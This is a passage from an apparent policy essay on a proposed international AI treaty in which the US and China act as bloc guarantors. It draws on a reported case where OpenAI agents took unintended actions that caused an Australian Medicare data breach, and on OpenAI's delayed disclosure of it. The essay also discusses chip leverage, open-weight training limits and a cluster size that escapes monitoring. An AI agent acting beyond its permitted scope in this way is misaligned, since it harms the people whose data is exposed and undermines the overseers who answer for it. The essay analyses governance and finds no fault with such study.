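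Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI wrote directly to an Australian agency, and Australian intelligence officials then contacted OpenAI. It records no US government involvement before the Australian prime minister's office heard about the incident. The US government may have known more than these documents show. But in the recorded exchanges the information came from OpenAI, and a US government that wanted to answer for the incident would have depended on OpenAI for information too.

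OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the delay unacceptable. A bloc leader does much the same as OpenAI when it clears an alarm. Beijing would probably react as Albanese did if it learned that Washington had spent four weeks privately examining an allied laboratory, even if Washington had been honest throughout. The leader would do better to report an alarm at once and explain it later. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, came to the same view, telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

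A government also cannot count on finding such incidents itself. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review its records, using about 7,000 dedicated processors. Investigating a suspected incident can be expensive, and the company under suspicion may be the only one with the records and computers to do it.

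### Whether the two leaders could act as guarantors

The supply of chips gives the United States strong leverage over its partners. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Under their draft, only members could own large numbers of AI chips, so the threat of losing them could help keep a member compliant. But Washington would need the other supplier countries' help to carry out the threat.

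China's position is weaker than that of the United States. Bessent calls Chinese chips "many years behind". He has an interest in running them down, but Scher and colleagues also describe China's supply chain as only emerging. If a founding member of the Shanghai organisation relied on American chips, it might have more to fear from Washington than from Beijing. China would then be answering for states it had little means of correcting, and the United States might end up enforcing the limit on both sides. Beijing would have good reason to refuse that arrangement.

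A bloc leader's better intelligence about its allies may be hard to use. Intelligence partners commonly agree not to pass on shared information without permission from the country that supplied it. American officials might learn from Australian intelligence that an alarm was false and still be unable to show Beijing how they knew. They might persuade Canberra to release a summary, but that would take time and convince Beijing less than the evidence itself.

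Any leader would find it hard to answer for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published many of them. Because nobody can recall the copies, the MIRI draft limits only how much further training people may give them, to 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, just small enough to escape monitoring, would reach that limit in about 73 days. A group in a country outside both blocs could exceed it with an American or Chinese model, possibly without either government knowing.

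Allies might also refuse the arrangement. The Executive Council would decide what they could train and which machines they could sell, and they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues accept that militarily and economically powerful states will join only if it suits their interests, and suggest that some could negotiate a seat on the Council. But each new seat would add a veto and make quick decisions harder. If Britain and France joined, for example, either could block a tighter limit that Washington and Beijing both wanted.

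The draft gives nobody the power to discipline the two leaders, who would probably cause most of the alarms. Allies may have some influence, because American companies want their business and goodwill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes how OpenAI sent Kwon to Sydney to apologise to the inquiry after the Medicare breach. He promised immediate notification of future breaches and supported mandatory reporting. Australia obtained those promises through a public hearing and the prospect of new laws, although it had no right to inspect the California laboratory where the agent came from.
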